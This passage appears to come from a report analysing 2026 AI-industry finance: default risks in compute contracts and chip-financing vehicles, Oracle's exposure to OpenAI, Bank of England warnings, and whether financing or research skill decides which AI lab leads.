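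Amazon and Google have good reasons to renegotiate. Their minimum-spend contracts with Anthropic total $231 billion, but their shares in the company were worth more than $300 billion at the IPO price. If they forced Anthropic into bankruptcy, they could lose more on the shares than on the contracts, especially since they could rent the chips to someone else. Letting Anthropic pay $10 billion three years late without interest would cost them about $1.6 billion at a 6% interest rate, which is small compared with the value of their shares.

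Paying rent with Broadcom's notes would give Anthropic time to recover, but Broadcom would lose more if Anthropic did not recover.

If Anthropic defaulted on the first chip vehicle while the vehicle still owed the full $34.5 billion, the losses would depend on what the chips sold for. The B lenders would lose money if the chips sold for less than $34.5 billion. If they sold for less than $30 billion, Broadcom would also have to pay, reportedly up to $29 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would therefore lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion or if Broadcom could not pay.

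If Anthropic failed during a general fall in demand for AI, the chips would sell for little, and Broadcom's guarantee would probably cost it the most when its own sales were falling. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is weakest when the lender needs it most.

American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant reject a building lease, and it limits the landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth. A landlord without a guarantor could therefore lose most of the rent on a lease with 20 years left. The limit does not usually protect a solvent guarantor, which makes Google's promises on Fluidstack's leases especially valuable to TeraWulf and its lenders.

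### Oracle's warning about its customers

Oracle is probably the supplier with the most to lose if OpenAI runs short of money. The company warned in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Form 10-K Annual Report* (June 2026) that customers might not pay. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the filing describes some customers as possibly "highly leveraged", meaning heavily in debt. Oracle said it could face defaults even if its credit checks worked properly, and that it might then be unable to rent the capacity to anyone else, or convert it to another use, on acceptable terms.

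Oracle did not name OpenAI in the warning, but no other customer has a contract nearly as large as OpenAI's, which is worth $300 billion. Such warnings are often routine, but Wallstreetcn considers this one unusually detailed, since most large technology companies describe their data-centre risks much more briefly.

ServerNews' *Oracle признала, что может прогореть на ИИ ЦОД* (2026) explains that Oracle often leases data centres from partners such as Crusoe. Oracle would have to keep paying for them even if OpenAI stopped paying Oracle. The site also says the contract covers five years, so OpenAI's payments should average $60 billion a year. Oracle's whole business generated $32.0 billion of operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, and after investment its free cash flow was negative $23.7 billion (Oracle, 2026). If OpenAI paid only half what it owed, the missing $30 billion a year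 would nearly equal that operating cash flow.

Investors have noticed the risk. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) notes that the rating agency S&P downgraded Oracle in July to BBB-, one step above junk. By November 12, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3% of the insured amount per year, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies roughly a 5% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking on risk.

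Dubitsky goes much further and argues that Oracle's rating is six steps too high, but he is a critic who has predicted a crisis at the company since 2025.

### How losses could spread

Many of the same investors lend to cloud companies, chip vehicles and data-centre developers, and all of these loans may depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. A pension fund might own Oracle bonds, part of a loan to a chip vehicle and shares in Amazon. A default by either lab could reduce the value of all three, even though they look like separate investments.

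The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. It also estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, though that total covers more than AI.

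The Bank was particularly concerned about special-purpose vehicles that rely on leases and guarantees. A guarantee may never cost anything, so it can be hard to see in the guarantor's accounts until a borrower defaults. The Bank said these commitments could "come under strain" if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. News such as OpenAI's flat sales in October and November could lower those expectations.

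A fall in share prices alone has not caused a crisis so far. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, and prices then partly recovered. The Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited and that the British financial system was resilient. But it expects AI companies, including some with weaker credit, to borrow even more in 2027, partly from private lenders.

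### Who would gain from a funding shock?

If investors suddenly refused to finance AI, Anthropic, which completed its IPO in November, could pay its bills for several years without new money. OpenAI would have to cut its spending or ask its suppliers for help much sooner.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab would probably also gain an advantage over other labs, because their parent companies can pay for compute from advertising profits. Google could use chips that its cloud customers had given up, but it would lose their rent, the value of its Anthropic shares would fall, and it might have to pay out on its guarantees. Epoch AI also forecast in June that the largest technology companies would spend more on investment than their businesses generate in cash. Google and Meta would therefore have to cut back too, but they could probably keep more of their plans than OpenAI could.

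A large parent company offers less protection if it depends on the same labs for its income. SpaceX could soon get about 43% of its revenue from Anthropic. If Anthropic left, SpaceXAI would have plenty of spare chips for its own models but much less money to develop them.

Smaller labs could benefit from a surplus because rental prices might fall sharply. A cloud company that has already bought its chips is better off renting them out at any price above their running costs than leaving them idle. In Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt site, running costs are about 21 cents per GB200-hour, compared with a full cost of $2.03. Prices would probably stop falling well above 21 cents, but if they halved, a small lab could rent twice as many chips for the same money.

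But many smaller labs also depend on investors and might lose their funding in the same shock. Labs with cash and no long contracts at the old prices would benefit most, though they would have to compete for the surplus compute with Google and Meta, which could rent or buy whole data centres.

The telecoms industry went through something similar around 2000. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their equipment. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Their lenders lost billions, but internet companies later got cheap bandwidth from the unused cable.

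Much of that cable had never carried any traffic, whereas AI labs have been short of chips for most of 2026 and their customers already pay for a large part of the cost. The cable also lasted for decades, so it was still useful when demand caught up, but AI chips may be obsolete within five or six years. If demand took that long to recover, the buildings and power connections would still be valuable, but most of the chips would not.

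## Does financing matter as much as research in the race?

A lab with more money can rent more chips, hire more researchers and go longer without making a profit. The claim that financing matters as much as research can mean several things:

- Money is necessary. A lab cannot lead the field without billions of dollars a year for compute.
- Money decides close races. If two labs have equally good researchers, the one with more compute will build better models and win more customers.
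- Money can replace skill. A rich enough company can take the lead even if its researchers are less capable than its rivals'.

There is strong evidence that a lab needs a great deal of money to lead. In close races, money has helped but has not decided the winner, and so far it has been a poor substitute for skill.

### Why research needs money

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments on chips. A simple model shows how money and skill combine:

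improvements found = (research budget / cost per experiment) × share of experiments that work

Suppose a lab spends $8 billion a year on experiments that cost $10 million each, and 5% of them lead to a better model. It runs 800 experiments and finds 40 improvements. A rival with half the budget would also find 40 if 10% of its experiments worked, or if its researchers could learn the same things from $5 million experiments. In this example, doubling the budget has the same effect as doubling the success rate, and a lab needs both money and good ideas to find anything. Real labs try their most promising ideas first, so doubling the budget probably brings less than twice as many improvements.

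Labs spend more on these experiments than on the people who design them. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, or 42% of all its costs, according to press figures compiled by Epoch AI. It spent $2.9 billion on everything other than compute, including salaries. Accounts published by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 show that both had spent 2.5 to 3 times as much on research compute as on staff.

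Compute also limits how many customers a lab can serve. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), in the spring the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A lab that cannot pay for more chips in such a market has to ration access to its models.

### What followers can skip

A lab that is content to follow the leaders may need much less money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total spending on research compute with their spending on final training runs, which produce the models they release. The rest goes to experiments, training data generated by other models, and models the companies never release.

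MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the amount of arithmetic it needed:

cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

An H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, can do about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour at full speed. At 25% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations would take 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

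| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

So for a leader like OpenAI, competing costs far more than a single training run. With $500 million in 2024, OpenAI could have paid for its final training runs but not for the research it used to decide what to train.

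A follower could learn from the leaders what works and spend most of its money on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because they have only three companies and the estimates are rough. The totals differ more strikingly than the shares. Both Chinese companies spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research compute, although they did so slightly later, when they could copy more.

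The gap in quality is much smaller than the gap in spending. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Both figures probably understate how far ahead the leaders are, because labs keep some of their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Followers also benefit from the leaders' spending. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a method called distillation. If the leading labs stopped exploring, followers would have less to copy and would need bigger research budgets.

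Being a few months behind also seems to reduce a lab's revenue a lot. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices, free downloads of their models, and some Western customers' reluctance to send data to China explain some of the difference. A lab with a small budget can therefore get close to the frontier without earning enough to take the lead.

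### Did OpenAI's extra money keep it ahead?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best test of whether money decides close races, because both have produced leading models but OpenAI long had far more compute. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. If compute decided the race, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead in 2026.

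Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the start of the year and $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's rose from about $21 billion to $40 billion. Quartz (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's share of American businesses' spending on AI had climbed to 40% and OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%.

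Some of Anthropic's lead in revenue comes from accounting. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of such sales. Without the 48% of revenue that Anthropic gets through cloud marketplaces, its July figure is about $34 billion, less than OpenAI's. It is therefore unclear which lab earned more in July, but Anthropic grew faster. Even $34 billion is nearly four times its total at the start of the year, while OpenAI's revenue only about doubled.

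The gap in compute between Anthropic and OpenAI was also smaller than the gap in their cloud bills. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. About 60% of its 2025 compute spending went to research, compared with roughly half at OpenAI, which had about a billion users to serve. Anthropic therefore spent about half as much as OpenAI on research compute. Tadepalli argues that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, so its success may owe more to money than a comparison of total spending suggests.

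Anthropic continued to favour research in 2026. Its compute bill for the first half was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. (Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research over the same period is larger than the whole bill, so it probably includes other research costs.)

Anthropic's choice of product mattered too. You and Bye suggest that its coding agents became good enough for a much larger market around the time it released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had more compute but had to divide it among more products, and later narrowed its focus to coding and business customers.

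Anthropic credits its skill in using compute. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, called the company "the most efficient users of compute" among the frontier labs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). Rao has an obvious interest in saying so, and no lab publishes figures that would let outsiders check. Anthropic has a team that studies how to predict the results of large training runs before paying for them. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team's leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models."

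By a rough estimate from its accounts, Anthropic's revenue growth came about equally from spending more on compute and from earning more per dollar of compute. *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose about 15-fold, from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later. Compute spending rose about fourfold, from roughly $2.2 billion to $8.9 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute rose about 3.7-fold.

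That calculation does not cleanly separate the effects of money and research. Anthropic earned more per dollar because it had better models, but also because it had newer chips and better products. It needed compute to develop those models.

OpenAI's models recovered ground over the summer. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's model capabilities index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Both labs had enough money to stay at the frontier, but OpenAI's larger budget did not give it a lasting lead.

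### Which came first, the money or the better model?

Even if the best-financed labs always had the best models, that would not prove that money was the reason. The causation could run the other way, because a better model brings in customers, whose payments help buy compute, and fast growth attracts investors.

One test is whether spending or revenue rose first. Josh You puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The table combines his figures with revenue and spending from other sources. Anthropic's 2026 figures are based on its filings. Its 2025 spending and OpenAI's 2025 figures come from press reports, and OpenAI's 2026 figures are its own forecasts.

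| Lab and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Under $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | Under $0.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.7 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.1 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | $1.7 |
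| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.8 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $36 billion | $50 billion | $0.7 |

Anthropic spent more than four times its revenue on compute in 2023, so it needed investors' money to develop its early models. In 2026, however, revenue rose before compute spending did. Annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, and compute spending rose about 70% in the second and 75% in the third. Amodei told developers in May that rapid growth had greatly increased Anthropic's need for computing power, according to a New York Times report quoted by Parekh.

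OpenAI also relied on investors first. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, but OpenAI's revenue was still only $28 million in 2022. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still expects to spend more on compute than it earns.

Anthropic's earlier success helped it borrow, and the loans are paying for compute that may help it succeed later. Its revenue grew tenfold in 2025, which gave lenders a reason to expect more growth. They provided nearly $50 billion for data centres and chips under a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI points out that lenders arranged much of this financing before revenue jumped in 2026. But little of the capacity it paid for could have been running when sales took off, so it cannot explain the jump.

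Investors also respond to disappointing results. By April, Axios was citing a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened, partly because investors preferred Anthropic's more cautious spending. In November, OpenAI still needed nearly half of the $20 billion it wanted to raise.

You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute produces better AI. OpenAI made much the same argument in a memo to investors. A lab that makes an important discovery can therefore have more money than its rivals a year later, which makes it hard to say whether research or financing put it ahead.

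Anthropic may soon spend as much on compute as OpenAI. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic started at $40 billion a year and OpenAI at $50 billion, and those rates continued, Anthropic would catch up in about nine months.

### Will two labs buy most of the world's compute?

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the loop to favour Anthropic and OpenAI over everyone else. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he predicts that the two labs will control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028 if current trends continue.

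Patel's argument depends on how much each company can earn from the same chips. He puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year for each megawatt, and says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt used to serve customers. A company with a weaker model might earn only $15 million from it. If chips are scarce, Anthropic can offer $25 million per megawatt and still make a profit, while the other company would lose money by matching the offer.

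| Year | New capacity worldwide | Share going to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 gigawatts | About 30% |
| 2027 | 50 gigawatts | 40–50% |
| 2028 | About 70 gigawatts | About 62% needed for half of the three-year total |

The shares for 2026 and 2027 are Patel's, and the 62% follows from his figures, using 45% for 2027. The requirement could be somewhat higher because of chips installed before 2026, or somewhat lower because newer chips do more work per watt. In a simpler illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with a 20% share in May 2026 and would have about 42% by the end of 2028 if their compute grew a third faster than the world's.

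The two labs would have difficulty paying for their roughly 75 gigawatts of new capacity, which would cost about $940 billion a year at $12.5 million per megawatt. Patel thinks prices would have to rise well above today's for the labs to take most new compute. At $25 million per megawatt, the same capacity would cost about $1.9 trillion a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion this autumn. If that tripled every year, it would reach $1.3 trillion by the end of 2028. If Anthropic kept growing by 23% every three months and OpenAI's revenue stayed flat, the total would be only about $530 billion. The forecast therefore requires much faster growth than the two labs have had recently. Patel also said that OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter, but the company reported an operating loss of $13.5 billion.

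Patel also mentions that Google, Meta or Amazon may refuse to sell so much of their capacity. Regulation or safety concerns could also stop the labs from releasing their best models, which would reduce their revenue per megawatt and let other companies outbid them. In his account, the labs can afford so much compute only while their models are better than everyone else's.

Money could limit the whole industry's growth even if it does not decide which lab leads. Patel doubts that chip suppliers will expand much faster over the next few years because "the world is capital constrained". Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Both could be right. Lenders have been willing to finance data centres that labs have promised to rent. But no lab makes such promises to the companies that supply mirrors for chipmaking machines, so these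 suppliers have to risk their own money on demand several years away.

### Can a rich company buy its way to the front?

Money does not seem to replace skill. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, yet neither had one of the top two models on Epoch AI's index in November 2026.

Google is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it seems, because DeepMind uses only part of Google's compute and probably had about as much as OpenAI. With that much, we would expect DeepMind to be near the front but not far ahead. Epoch AI judged in May that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents but still in the race. However, DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic still overtook it in coding.

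Meta has tried hardest to buy research skill directly. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta has not taken the lead since, but a new team needs time to train models, and this one had to share chips with Meta's other products.

SpaceX is a clearer counterexample. It owns Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and has leased part of it to labs with more successful models. According to the xAI memo described earlier, the company was using only 11% of its chips' theoretical speed in training, a problem that buying more chips would not have fixed. SpaceX's wealth may still help it later, since it can spend the rent on researchers and new models.

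Amazon's experience also suggests that money alone does not put a lab ahead. Raschka put Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer has much less money. But Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its compute, so the gap does not show what Amazon could achieve if it tried to lead.

Money may become a better substitute for skill as AI does more of the research. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use $600 million a year, just over 1% of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget. OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower than the list price.

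That share could grow quickly. In October Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. Six more doublings would raise the total from $600 million to $38 billion a year, so use cannot keep growing at this pace for long without agents taking up most of the company's compute. If they did, a lab's research output would depend much more directly on how much compute it could afford.

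For now, AI cannot fully replace skilled staff. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Researchers still have to decide which ideas are worth testing and check the results. In the simple model at the start of this section, agents can lower the cost of experiments but may do much less to increase the share that succeed.

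Even when AI agents improve, money alone may not buy the best ones. A rich company with weak models can pay for Claude or GPT to help its researchers, but the leading labs can keep their most capable models for themselves, which would give them an advantage in research.

More disclosure would help settle how far compute can replace people. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began reporting how much of its research is done by AI and how it allocates its compute. If other labs published the same figures, outsiders could check whether labs that spend more on AI systems that do research improve faster.
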